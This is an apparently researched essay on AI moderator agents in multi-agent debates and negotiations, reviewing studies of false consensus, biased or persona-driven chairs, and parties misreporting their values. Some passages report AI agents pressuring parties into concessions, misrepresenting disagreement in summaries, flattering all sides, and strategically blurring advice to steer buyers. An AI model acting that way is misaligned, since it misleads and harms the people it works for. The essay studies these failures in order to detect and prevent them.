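Once the parties seem to agree, a moderator can accept the result or ask them to keep looking. In *Leadership as Coordination Control*, Kwak (2026) studied this choice in teams of three models that answered questions about common sense, plausible explanations and social norms. The models first answered independently, producing an initial majority. A controller modelled on a style of human leadership then decided whether to accept the answers, ask for revisions or have them explore alternatives.

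The "transactional" controller compared each answer with a standard, then accepted it or sent it back. The "transformational" controller gave the team a shared goal and each agent a different line of inquiry. The "situational" controller reopened the discussion when the agents' answers differed or their reasons seemed to conflict, and otherwise moved to close it. Kwak defines a team's recovery rate as the share of wrong majorities it corrected, and its breakage rate as the share of correct majorities it overturned.

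| Controller | Recovery | Breakage |
|---|---|---|
| None, free discussion | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| Transactional | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Transformational | 10.6% | 4.1% |
| Situational | 14.0% | 4.1% |

The transactional controller almost always confirmed the initial majority, so the discussion added practically nothing to a vote. Reopening corrected more errors but also created some. The change in accuracy compared with an immediate vote is

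P(majority wrong) × recovery − P(majority right) × breakage.

Given the rates in the table, a moderator that uses situational control, repeatedly asking "are you sure?", does more good than harm only if the initial majority is wrong more than about 23% of the time.

Even where majorities were often wrong, the situational controller rarely did better than free discussion. It had a significant advantage in only one of the 12 main combinations of model and task. In that case, Llama-4-Scout answered 51.3% of the social-norm questions correctly with the controller and 43.3% without it. On difficult maths problems, Gemma's agents corrected 76% of wrong majorities in free discussion. The controller interfered with this self-correction, and the rate fell to 39%.

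Kwak also tried a coordinator with no limits on what it could write and no rules about when to step in. This version most resembles a moderator with a short, general prompt, and it reduced accuracy by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points on all four of Gemma's task sets. Timing also mattered, since reopening discussions at random worked less well than responding to disagreement.

Similar reasoning applies to negotiation, although a negotiation has no correct answer. Suppose A and B are about to settle on 2 X for 1 Y, for a total gain of 150. If the moderator reopens the talks, they might find 3 X for 2 Y and gain another 100 between them, or the talks might collapse and they would lose the 150. Reopening raises the expected total only if finding the better trade is more than 1.5 times as likely as a collapse. The moderator can remove most of this risk by first having both parties provisionally accept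 2 X for 1 Y, which stands unless they both prefer another deal.

### How pressure to agree produces false consensus

A moderator pushing for agreement can start treating objections as obstacles. Suppose B offers 2 Y for 3 X, which would give it a gain of 75, but A insists on 3 Y for the same 3 X, which would give B only 30. B objects to giving up a third Y. The moderator summarises this as "B has some remaining concerns" and asks for flexibility. That summary becomes the latest account of B's position in the transcript, and both parties build on it. After a few more appeals, B accepts. Its principal gains 45 points less than under B's own offer, though B has received no new information about the goods or about A.

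Mild requests from a moderator may amount to strong pressure when they are repeated. Hao and colleagues found that models change some of their answers when asked to reconsider, even if the request contains no new information. If a party had a 10% chance of giving way at each request, the chance that it would give way at least once in five requests would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The real figure for a bargaining agent is unknown.

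A program that knows B's values can block a trade that leaves B worse off than no deal, but 3 X for 3 Y would pass that test. To detect pressure from the moderator, the program would have to ask B privately why it changed its mind and check whether B can give any reason other than the moderator's requests. Debaters ended up with more similar statements under Reza's consensus-building moderator, and a moderator like that could make a concession made under pressure look like real agreement.

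No published experiment appears to have measured how often mediators press model parties into such deals. The closest evidence comes from simulated medical teams, where models play specialists and another agent often combines their views. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,400 cases from six such systems. During each discussion, an auditing model looked for ten types of failure but did not intervene.

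In 98% of cases, at least one agent repeated its initial view instead of re-examining the evidence. Agreement after several rounds could therefore look like independent confirmation when the agents were only repeating themselves. In 5.1% of cases, the group kept a wrong majority answer although an agent had given the correct one. In one such case, an agent saw that the ventricles in a brain scan were enlarged, but the final summary gave the view of the two agents that considered them normal.

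The agents that combined the specialists' views caused further problems. Zhu and colleagues counted "authority bias" when a summary relied on an agent's title instead of the evidence, and "contradiction neglect" when it failed to address incompatible arguments. The table shows how often each occurred when a system wrote summaries in successive rounds.

| Failure | First round | Second round | Third round |
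|---|---|---|---|
| Authority bias | 35.3% | 63.2% | 68.8% |
| Contradiction neglect | 3.4% | 53.2% | 69.8% |

Longer discussions may not cause the increase in these failures, since cases that needed a second or third round probably had more disagreement to begin with. Medical experts also rejected 48 of 200 failures the auditor had flagged, so the auditor was somewhat strict. Even so, the summaries were least reliable after longer discussions, when readers most needed an accurate account of who disagreed and why.

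In one of these cases, three specialists chose the same answer using incompatible rules for classifying cancer in the lymph nodes. The summarising agent described the conflict as a difference in terminology. Negotiators can also agree only in appearance, for instance if both accept "a balanced exchange" while A has 3 X for 3 Y in mind and B has 3 X for 1 Y. Requiring them to formally accept exact quantities would prevent this misunderstanding, but not a concession made under pressure.

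### An agent whose job is to disagree

Adding a dissenter is one remedy. *Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave simulated medical teams a "Catfish Agent" that challenges emerging agreement. A moderator first rates how difficult the case is. In a simple case, the dissenter only reviews the moderator's draft diagnosis. In a harder one, it joins the discussion as a specialist in an assigned field, and in the hardest it can move between teams and choose its own medical role.

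The dissenting agent adjusts the strength of its challenge to how the other agents agreed. If they are converging on thin evidence, it gently asks them to consider alternatives. If they have reached a conclusion without solid support, it asks pointed questions about their assumptions, and if they agreed quickly and uncritically, it attacks their reasoning directly. Wang and colleagues designed this scale because weak dissent is easy to ignore and excessive dissent can derail a discussion. In cases of intermediate difficulty, the discussion ends if the agents still agree after two challenges in a row.

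On difficult questions from two medical tests, two existing systems reached an answer without meaningful discussion in 61% to 89% of cases. The new system did so in 17% of cases on one test and 11% on the other. Across nine sets of questions, its accuracy averaged 12.7 percentage points higher than that of DeepSeek-R1, the best earlier model in the comparison. The new system also used a different underlying model and organised the teams differently, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the dissenter.

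Silent agreement was also not a very reliable sign of error. In one of the older systems, agents agreed silently on 64.0% of the questions in the first test, and those questions accounted for 61.9% of its errors. Silent answers were therefore about as likely to be right as the others. In the other comparisons of older systems, silent agreement was more common among errors than among all questions, but only by about 2 to 7 percentage points. A moderator should treat quick agreement as a reason to check the deal, and accept the deal if it passes.

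In a negotiation, a dissenter could argue against the draft deal on behalf of each principal in turn. If the draft trades 3 of A's X for 3 of B's Y, the dissenter might ask B why it is giving up a third Y. It should then challenge A's concessions too, since challenging only B's would make it B's advocate. Nobody appears to have tested such an agent in bargaining, and every challenge takes up messages that the parties could have used to make offers.

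### The case against a passive moderator

A moderator's silence favors a party that already has an advantage, even though the evidence so far might suggest that a moderator should say as little as possible. If A writes most of the messages, names every price and ignores B's questions, a moderator that doesn't intervene lets A continue. One participant can silence another if nobody stops it, just as an autocratic chair with binding power can.

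Mild intervention may not be enough. Parisi and colleagues' facilitators spoke a little less than once a minute, and the imbalance between talkative and quiet participants remained. In 39 comments, people asked for more active guidance from the summarising facilitator, such as concrete options. Participants who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer having no facilitator (a correlation of −0.32) and slightly more likely to prefer the principles version, which asked more questions (0.22). People with a lot at stake in a negotiation may well have the same preferences.

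Groups can also stay stuck if left alone. In Kwak's one successful case, Llama-4-Scout's teams corrected 4% of their wrong majorities in free discussion and 28% when the situational controller reopened the question. In the hard *ProMediate* negotiations, the generic mediator reacted slowly and the result was about the same as with no mediator. The parties there had instructions to compete, but their prompts also described them as willing to compromise. Agents told only to maximise their own gains might be even harder to influence.

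Waiting is especially harmful when the number of messages is limited. In Erdogan and colleagues' trading experiment, for example, if the current offer is 3 X for 3 Y when B sends the eighth and last message, B can only accept it for 30 points or leave with nothing. A moderator would have to suggest 3 X for 2 Y earlier. *ProMediate*'s social mediator had guidance to intervene about every five to seven turns, which in an eight-message negotiation might mean speaking once, after most of the bargaining was over.

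Designers should therefore not tell a moderator to intervene at a fixed frequency. They can list the events that call for a response, such as two rounds of unchanged offers, a question that the other party has ignored, or an approaching final offer when a better trade is still available. The same prompt can limit the moderator's force by requiring it to quote an objection before replying to it, and by forbidding it from asking the same party for the same concession twice unless something new has come up. These rules would let the moderator interrupt a domineering party early and often, but stay silent during a long exchange while both sides are still improving their offers.

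## How a biased moderator shifts the outcome, and how to detect it

A moderator is biased if it systematically favours one party for reasons outside its criterion of fairness. It can do this even while giving both sides equal time and quoting every objection. The bias can come from the moderator's prompt, the underlying model's tendencies, differences in what each party learns, or the order of speaking. A party's false reports can also mislead an unbiased moderator. A single negotiation rarely reveals these problems, partly because even a fairly large bias may not change the deal.

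### How much bias it takes to change a deal

Suppose the moderator gives A's gain a weight of w and B's gain a weight of 1 − w. Among the deals in which both parties gain, it proposes the one with the largest value of

w × a + (1 − w) × b.

The moderator's objective is the social optimum when w is 0.5, the best outcome for A when w is 1, and the best outcome for B when w is 0. The table shows the weighted value of the three relevant trades in the X and Y market.

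| w | 3 X for 3 Y | 3 X for 2 Y | 3 X for 1 Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 198 | 145 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 125 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 126 | 115 | 104 |
| 0.3 | 102 | 105 | 108 |

At w = 0.4, the moderator counts each of B's points one and a half times as much as each of A's but proposes the same trade as an unbiased moderator. At w = 0.3, it proposes 3 X for 1 Y, which cuts A's gain from 270 to 80. Each Y is worth 95 to A and 45 to B, so giving a Y to A raises the moderator's weighted total as long as 95w is more than 45(1 − w). This is true when w is above 45/140, or about 0.32. Below that, the total is higher when B keeps as many Y as possible, so the moderator skips the compromise of 3 X for 2 Y.

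Even a moderator entirely on A's side would make the same proposal here as an unbiased one, because the social optimum is already A's best deal.

A moderator biased towards B can also look fair, because the smaller-gain rule selects 3 X for 1 Y too. A different market can distinguish bias from fairness. When A values X and Y at 10 and 90, and B values them at 60 and 40, the rule selects 3 X for 2 Y, but a moderator with a w of 0.3 would still propose 3 X for 1 Y, which gives A a gain of 60 and B a gain of 140.

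The jump happens because the moderator adds the gains. If it multiplied them, maximising a^w × b^(1 − w), it would propose 3 X for 3 Y when w was above 0.68, 3 X for 2 Y when w was between 0.38 and 0.68, and 3 X for 1 Y when w was below 0.38. Setting w to 0.5 is equivalent to maximising the Nash product, and a moderate bias in either direction from there changes the deal.

Price negotiations are much more sensitive to a moderator's bias. In the used-car example, where buyer and seller have $1,000 to divide, a moderator that maximizes the weighted sum of their gains would give everything to the seller as soon as the seller's weight, w, exceeded 0.5. One that maximizes the weighted product would give the seller a share of exactly w. A language model is unlikely to apply a fixed w, but the calculation shows why testers should not judge bias from one market.

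### A chair with a personality

Bai and colleagues' simulated surgery department provides the clearest evidence that a few lines of prompt can shift an outcome. Only the prompts of the chair and its deputy varied between conditions. In October 2026, the department's seven agents discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord.

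The autocratic chair had to decide quickly and reject objections briskly. The avoidant chair had to magnify any risk a colleague raised, ask for more evidence and shift the decision onto the family where it could. The consultative chair had to ask at least two junior colleagues for their opinions and revise its plan if an objection had merit. Each version ran three times per case.

| Chair | Operate now | More tests first | Surgery planned, now or later | All three runs agree | Agreement expected by chance |
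|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 42% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 48% | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 7% | 100% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 95% | 88% | 90% | 86% |

Compared with the chair without a persona, the autocratic chair chose immediate surgery more often in 13 of the 20 cases and less often in none, while the avoidant chair chose it less often in 17 cases and more often in none. Nearly every ruling still planned surgery at some point, so the personas mainly changed its timing. Bai and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic shift away from the chair without a persona. They don't claim that this baseline was right, because the published treatment was only one team's choice.

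The last two columns show that the personas made rulings more uniform across repeated runs without making them depend more consistently on the case. The autocratic and avoidant chairs look far more reliable than the one without a persona, but rulings often match by chance when most of them are the same. If 56 of 60 rulings are "operate now", three picked at random will all match about (56/60)³, or 81%, of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for such chance agreement, was 0.31 without a persona, 0.20 for the autocratic chair and 0.31 for the avoidant one.

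This uniformity can hide an oversight, as it did in the case of a 75-year-old man who had trouble walking. His scans suggested both a compressed spinal cord and hydrocephalus, an excess of fluid in the brain. The chair without a persona recommended surgery in one run, conservative care in another and more tests in a third. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation all three times and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. In the published case, surgeons performed that operation, but the man's walking kept getting worse over the following year, and he then needed a shunt to drain the fluid.

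The consultative chair is the closest of the four to a moderator told to give everyone a fair hearing. With this chair, the deputy raised 6.2 objections per run, compared with 3.4 without a persona, but the rate of operating now was not detectably different. This suggests that a fairer procedure may not change the outcome by itself, although 20 cases can't rule out a modest effect.

### Rules, character traits and the deputy

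Bai and colleagues also wrote each persona as a description of character, without mentioning treatment or how to run the meeting. For instance, they described the autocratic chair as having self-esteem that depended on being right, and the avoidant chair as thinking first about who would be held responsible.

These descriptions kept more than half of the effect. The autocratic chair now chose immediate surgery in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant one in 15%. Both still differed from the original chair in how soon they committed and how much they checked, but they no longer did the things that would break a norm of medical practice:

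| Behaviour | No persona | Written as rules | Written as traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic chair leaves a warning sign unaddressed | 50.0% | 71.8% | 50.1% |
| Autocratic chair's plan includes a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant chair involves the family in the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

Bai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models' safety training may suppress such behaviour unless a prompt names it. The result suggests that telling a moderator "you are a fair-minded person" could change when it closes the talks but not whether it answers an ignored objection. A designer who wants the objection answered should make that an explicit rule.

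The experiment changed the deputy's prompt along with the chair's, an important weakness because the measured effects reflect both agents together. With an autocratic chair, the deputy's rules told it to offer a single option and soften its disagreement, and its objections fell from 3.4 per run to 1.0. The chair may therefore have been more decisive partly because it heard less opposition. This is unlikely to explain everything, because the deputy's rules also told it to offer the most conservative option it could defend, and the chair operated more often anyway. When the deputy read only a description of the chair's character, it raised 3.0 objections per run, and the chair's rulings still shifted.

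A partial repeat on ten cases used GPT-5.6-Terra for both roles. The autocratic prompt raised the rate of immediate surgery by 30 percentage points and the avoidant one lowered it by 50. Rewording the rules gave shifts of 50 points in each direction. Changing the model shifted the rate by only 3 to 20 points for each version of the chair, so the persona mattered more here than which of the two models was used.

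The program also gave the chair a list of the most important warning signs when it had to decide. Every version of the chair acted on most of them. The autocratic chair acted on 76%, but ignored many of the warnings that appeared only in the transcript. A negotiation program could similarly give the moderator a list of open objections before it proposes a deal.

### Habits of the underlying model

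Even without a persona, a moderator still has its model's habits, such as agreeing with whoever is talking. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built a mediator that talks to each human party alone before the negotiation. Its first version was excessively affirming in 36.6% of cases. Prompt changes reduced this to 16.8%, about the level of professional human mediators.

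A moderator that affirms everybody can favour the party that makes the bolder claims. If A calls 3 X for 3 Y the only reasonable trade and B says it could perhaps accept less than it hoped, a moderator that warmly validates both statements strengthens A's demand and B's concession. Bergen and Kraus didn't measure this, so it is only a possible effect.

A model can also favor one party by assuming facts. *LLMediator* (2023), which describes a GPT-4 tool for settling disputes online, gives an example in which the model's message seems to imply that one party was responsible for packaging a product safely, which might have been the point in dispute. In one mode of the tool, a human mediator reads each draft and could remove such a sentence, but in the autonomous mode the message goes straight to the parties.

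### Telling one party more than the other

A moderator can steer people without lying, by choosing how precise its messages are. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models an adviser that privately tells each buyer in a series whether a car is good. Each buyer also sees what the earlier buyers did. The adviser knows no more than the buyers, can't lie and can't pick out convenient facts. It controls only the message's precision (the probability that the message is right), which the buyers know.

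Suppose the earlier purchases suggest a 60% chance that the car is good, and the next message will say that it is bad. If the message is right 70% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the car is good as

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.39,

and the buyer walks away. If the message is right only 55% of the time, the same formula gives 0.27/0.49, or about 0.55, and the buyer goes ahead. An adviser that wants sales will therefore blur its messages once opinion is on its side. The next buyer then learns nothing from this purchase, because the buyer would have made it whatever the message said.

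In simulations where the car was bad, biased advisers lowered buyers' welfare by 40% to 50% compared with leaving the messages unchanged. Language models acting as advisers adopted a strategy similar to the mathematically optimal one. However, their prompts told them to sell the car, so the result shows what a model can do with a biased goal, not that a model told to be fair would start acting this way.

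In the X and Y negotiation, a moderator could tell A that B "loses 45 points with each Y it gives up", but tell B only that A "cares quite a lot about Y". Both statements are true, but A now has a much better idea of how far it can push. A tester can look for this bias by counting the concrete facts the moderator gives each party about the other.

### Who speaks first

Earlier speakers can influence a discussion just because later speakers respond to what they said. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested this with teams of one stronger and two weaker models, which debated multiple-choice questions for four rounds and then voted. They ran every debate twice, once with the stronger model speaking first and once with it speaking last. The study covered ten combinations of models and almost 800 questions.

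Xu and colleagues measured influence by counting how often the team adopted each side's answer to questions on which the two sides had disagreed before the debate. When the stronger model spoke last, it had substantially less influence and the team answered fewer questions correctly. Telling the stronger model to be less agreeable restored some of its influence. Even a moderator that never expresses a view could give one side the same advantage by always calling on it first.

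Speaking first doesn't always give an advantage. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent debate in all six possible speaking orders. Early on, all the agents' attitudes leaned right if the Republican opened and left if the Democrat did, but by the closing remarks the choice of opener mostly made no difference. In *CalBench* (2026), where agents arrange meetings while protecting private information, going first affected privacy, but the final schedules were about equally far from ideal for first and later speakers (1.84 and 1.86 above the ideal).

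Deadlines may explain part of this variation. In Erdogan and colleagues' price negotiations, speaking order mattered much less when the talks lasted six messages than when they lasted two. A moderator that closes the talks early may therefore preserve an advantage that would have faded. But Xu and colleagues still found an effect after four full rounds, so allowing more time doesn't reliably remove the advantage.

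### Why the other agents may not correct the bias

The parties can object to a biased moderator, and often should. Several experiments suggest that models object less than one might hope, although none of these experiments involved bargaining.

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, had two agents discuss for 12 turns which of two pieces of writing was better. One agent was named "General Public" and the other had one of nine titles, such as judge, leader or expert, but their instructions were otherwise identical. The General Public agent usually moved towards the titled agent's choice. On one set of texts, for example, DeepSeek R1's General Public agent shared the expert's choice in 91.7% of cases at the start and in all of them by the fourth turn.

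To find out whether the title or the arguments caused this, Choi and colleagues took conversations between two ordinary agents and changed only the second agent's title. The table shows how often the first agent's choice matched the second agent's early choice on one of the two sets of texts.

| Model and second agent's title | At the start | After four turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, General Public | 91.3% | 98.8% |
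| GPT-4o, Expert | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek R1, General Public | 93.8% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek R1, Expert | 85.0% | 98.8% |

The "expert" title mainly made the agent holding it more independent. An ordinary second agent nearly always agreed with the first, whereas an "expert" more often formed its own view and kept it. The first agent then gave way with DeepSeek R1 but mostly didn't with GPT-4o, where it moved no further towards an expert than towards another ordinary agent. "Deference to authority" therefore describes only some of these results, since in others the title led to a lasting disagreement.

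Titled agents that rated both texts equally did not influence GPT-4o's ordinary agents, so a moderator that only asks questions may have less influence than one that proposes a deal. Titles based on formal position, such as judge or foreman, had less effect than those based on expertise or respect, so calling a moderator an "expert negotiator" may give its proposals more weight than calling it the chair. Choi and colleagues caution that expertise may matter more when the task is to judge quality, as it was here.

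A bias can also grow when several agents share it. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict which students would fail a course, and secretly told some of the agents to favour women, or men, in borderline cases. They measured bias by adding the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. If the predicted failure rate fell from 30% to 20% for women and rose from 30% to 35% for men, the bias in favour of women would be 0.15.

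In their largest system, one agent summarised patterns in the data, a second made a prediction, and a third acted as judge whenever that prediction disagreed with a conventional statistical model. The table shows the bias in favour of women on the mathematics data when only one agent had the instruction, the sum of those three effects, and the bias when all three agents had it.

| Model | Summary only | Prediction only | Judge only | Sum of the three | All together |
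|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.076 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 0.087 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that interaction amplifies bias beyond the sum of the separate effects. Their figures clearly support this only for Gemini 3. For GPT-5.4, the difference is about as large as the uncertainty, and for the other three models, the combined effect is smaller than the sum.

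With Gemini 3, the biased judge had almost no effect on its own, because few cases reached it. Once the other agents were biased as well, they disagreed with the statistical model more often, and more cases went to the judge. A moderator with binding power could therefore look harmless in a test with cooperative parties but do real damage when it has more disputes to settle.

Even without any instruction, agents built on one model often share a slight preference. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains how a group can turn this into near-unanimity, using an equation from the physics of magnets. Let m be the group's average position, from −1 if everyone chooses one option to +1 if everyone chooses the other. In a simplified version for large groups, the position in the next round is

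m(next) = tanh((J × m + h) / T),

where tanh is a function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. J is the strength of the agents' tendency to conform, h is their shared lean, and T is the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

With a small lean (h/T = 0.05), agents that ignored each other would split about 52 to 48. If J/T is 0.5, the group settles at roughly 55 to 45. If J/T is 1.5, it settles at about 94 to 6, although no individual agent has a stronger preference than before. The change comes when J/T passes 1, and lowering the temperature is enough to make that happen.

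Okawa's experiments followed this pattern. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents choosing investments at a low temperature settled into a strong preference for American shares within a round or two. Higher temperatures made this less likely. Mixing models also narrowed the range of outcomes. As Okawa varied the bias, groups of three copies of one model ended up between −0.7 and 0.5, while a mixed group of three stayed between −0.5 and 0.2.

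Bargaining parties want different things, so they should conform less than agents looking for a common answer. But the moderator may well run on the same model as both parties. If that model is slightly biased toward sellers, for example, neither party is likely to notice the bias in the moderator's summaries. Testing only at a low temperature would make the bias even harder to detect, because repeated runs would give similar results and so seem reliable.

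### The case for a partial moderator

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003), a study of human conflict, argues that mediators can be more believable when they are biased, although they are usually expected to be neutral. It considers a mediator that warns one side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. A mediator that only wants peace has a reason to say this whether or not it is true, so the warning carries little information. The same warning is more believable from a mediator on your own side, because it would have told you to stand firm if it thought you could.

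Kydd's examples are the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, who sympathized with Britain, warned Argentina's generals that the British would fight. The warning was true, but the generals did not believe it. In 1999 Viktor Chernomyrdin, an envoy from Serbia's ally Russia, gave Slobodan Milosevic a similar warning about a NATO invasion, and Milosevic then accepted the proposals on offer.

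The same logic applies to the X and Y market. Suppose A can either insist on 3 X for 3 Y or offer 3 X for 2 Y. B accepts the first deal with probability p and otherwise walks away, but will certainly accept the second. The moderator estimates p and advises A.

| What the moderator wants to maximise | Value if A insists | Value if A concedes | Advises A to insist if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's gain | 270p | 175 | p is above 65% |
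| The total gain | 300p | 250 | p is above 83% |
| The chance of a deal | p | 1 | never |
| The Nash product | 8,100p | 13,125 | never |

A moderator that maximizes the Nash product will urge A to concede even when it predicts with certainty that B would accept less. A therefore learns nothing about B from this advice, and if A understands the moderator's objective, it should ignore any claim that B is about to leave. But if a moderator on A's side advises a concession, A can infer that p is below 65%. A fairness instruction may therefore make a moderator's warnings that B will leave somewhat less credible.

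Later work limits the argument. *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper on how parties select a mediator, finds that they accept a biased one only if the bias is not too strong. Once accepted, such a mediator can be as effective as a neutral one, but the paper does not find it more effective. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* adds that a mediator with a strong interest in a conflict may want something that neither side wants. It also discusses the view that the mediator's relationship with both sides matters more than its closeness to one.

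Kydd does not explain how the mediator learns what the other side will do. This is a serious gap for a moderator agent, because B has little reason to reveal its limits to a moderator that openly favours A. The argument also applies only to passing on information about a party's resolve, and it depends on the parties knowing which side the mediator favours, so it does not justify a hidden bias.

Unlike a diplomat, a program can be made to keep to a published rule, as the delegation mediators of Tewolde and colleagues do. Kydd dismisses theories in which the mediator mechanically follows such a rule, because a real mediator would break it whenever doing so would prevent a war. If the parties can verify a program's rule, they don't have to guess at the moderator's motives, and a biased moderator has less of an advantage.

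### A role-swap test

The most direct way to detect bias is to run the same negotiation twice, swapping the parties' labels the second time. Each party keeps its model, goods, values and private instructions, but the moderator knows it as "Party A" in one run and "Party B" in the other. A tester could instead swap company names, nationalities or anything else that should not matter. If the moderator's treatment depends only on the negotiation, a given party should do equally well on average under both labels.

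Suppose a party gets 58% of the gains under one label and 50% under the other. (All the numbers in this test are invented.) If s is the share it would get without any effect of the label and d is the effect, then

s + d = 58 and s − d = 50,

so s is 54 and d is 4. The label is worth 4 percentage points either way. The remaining advantage, 54% rather than 50%, belongs to the party itself. Perhaps it values the goods differently or runs on a better model. A tester who had seen only the 58% would have blamed the moderator for twice as much bias as the labels caused.

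Swapping the goods and values of the parties labelled "A" and "B" also distinguishes a biased moderator from one that follows the smaller-gain rule. A moderator following the rule will still propose the trade that gives the larger share to the party with B's original values, now labelled "A". A moderator that favours the label "B" will switch to proposing full exchange, because that is now the best deal for the party with that label.

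Speaking order has to be swapped separately from the labels, or their effects can't be told apart. Suppose the 58% is an average of 61% when the party speaks first and 55% when it speaks second, and the 50% is an average of 53% and 47%. Speaking order then shifts the result by 3 points either way, in addition to the label's 4. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) used the same four combinations, with every agent playing both sides and both starting positions. It averaged the results to remove the bias from its comparison of models, but a test of the moderator has to report the difference.

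The calculation assumes that the label helps one side as much as it hurts the other, which is not always true of models. When Wu and colleagues used a single predicting agent, the instruction to favour women shifted the mathematics predictions by 0.246 on average, and the instruction to favour men shifted them by 0.095. A third run with meaningless codes as names would show whether the 54% is the midpoint.

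Chance can also produce a gap of 8 points. If a party's share typically varies by about 20 points from one negotiation to the next, a tester needs roughly 100 negotiations under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap at the usual 5% significance level. With only 20 under each, a gap of 8 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The tester should also report how many negotiations ended without a deal, since a biased moderator might drive the disadvantaged party away, and the averages would leave out those cases.

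Even a reliable difference doesn't prove that the moderator caused it, because the parties can react to labels too. The test therefore needs controls:

| Condition | Share as "A" | Share as "B" | Value of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moderator | 55% | 53% | 1 point |
| Neutral moderator | 57% | 51% | 3 points |
| Moderator told to be fair | 58% | 50% | 4 points |
| Moderator told to be fair, on a second model | 55% | 53% | 1 point |

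In this example, the parties account for 1 point, a neutral moderator adds 2, and the fairness instruction adds only 1. With a second model, the moderator adds nothing, so the bias depends on the first model, and rewriting the instruction would be the wrong first step.

The choice of negotiation also affects whether the test detects a bias. In the X and Y market, a bias might stay below the threshold in every run, and the test would miss it. If the parties negotiate over a price, or can add money to the trade, the moderator can shift the outcome by small amounts. The tester can then repeat the swap in several markets with different values, and with parties that disagree more sharply, before trusting the moderator with a real dispute.

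## How a party can exploit a moderator that seeks fairness

Even an unbiased moderator will favour a party that misleads it. To balance the parties' interests and decide who should concede, a moderator needs information about what each trade is worth to them, and this usually comes from the parties themselves. Each party therefore has a reason to overstate what it would lose by conceding and understate what the other side would lose.

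### How a false value changes the proposal

In the X and Y market, suppose B says each Y is worth 60 to it, when the true value is 45. A and B report everything else truthfully, and the moderator proposes only trades that appear to help both. The moderator therefore rejects 3 X for 3 Y, because B would seem to receive 165 and give up 180. B's gain appears to be 45 instead of 75 from 3 X for 2 Y, and 105 instead of 120 from 3 X for 1 Y.

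| Moderator's rule | Honest trade | False claim | New trade | Liar's true gain | Other party's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 3 X for 3 Y | B: Y is worth 60 | 3 X for 2 Y | 30 → 75 | 270 → 175 |
| Largest Nash product | 3 X for 2 Y | B: Y is worth 60 | 3 X for 1 Y | 75 → 120 | 175 → 80 |
| Smaller-gain rule | 3 X for 1 Y | A: Y is worth 60 | 3 X for 2 Y | 80 → 175 | 120 → 75 |

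B's lie has no effect under the smaller-gain rule, but only because that rule already selects B's best deal. A can exploit the rule by lying in the other direction. If A says a Y is worth 60 to it rather than 95, its gain from trading 3 X for 1 Y seems to be only 45, so the moderator gives it a second Y. Any claim from 23 to 89 has the same effect, so a much smaller lie would work. A claim of 20 would get A all three Y, for a true gain of 270.

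Under the Nash product, both parties can profit from lying. Suppose A can claim that a Y is worth only 11 to it, and B can claim that a Y is worth 85. The table shows their true gains, A's first.

| | B is honest | B claims 85 |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 175, 75 | 80, 120 |
| A claims 11 | 270, 30 | 85, 65 |

The moderator's attempt to be fair creates a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by lying in its report, whatever the other does. But if both lie, the only trade that still appears to help both is 2 X for 1 Y, and each ends up with less than if both had been honest.

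### What no procedure can guarantee

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no rule, however clever, can completely solve the problem for the simplest kind of sale.

Their theorem concerns one seller with a single indivisible object and one buyer who pays in money. Each knows what the object is worth to them but only how likely the other's possible values are. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a known range. The ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. Both sides want to maximise their expected gain. Under these conditions, no procedure can have all four of these properties:

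- Honesty is each side's best strategy if the other side is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.
- Nobody else has to contribute money.

The theorem covers conversations as well as formal reports. A coordinator could ask the parties for their true values, carry out whatever strategies they would have used in a conversation, and reach the same result. Economists call this the revelation principle. As long as the parties bargain strategically, the theorem still applies even if a moderator asks better questions or allows more rounds.

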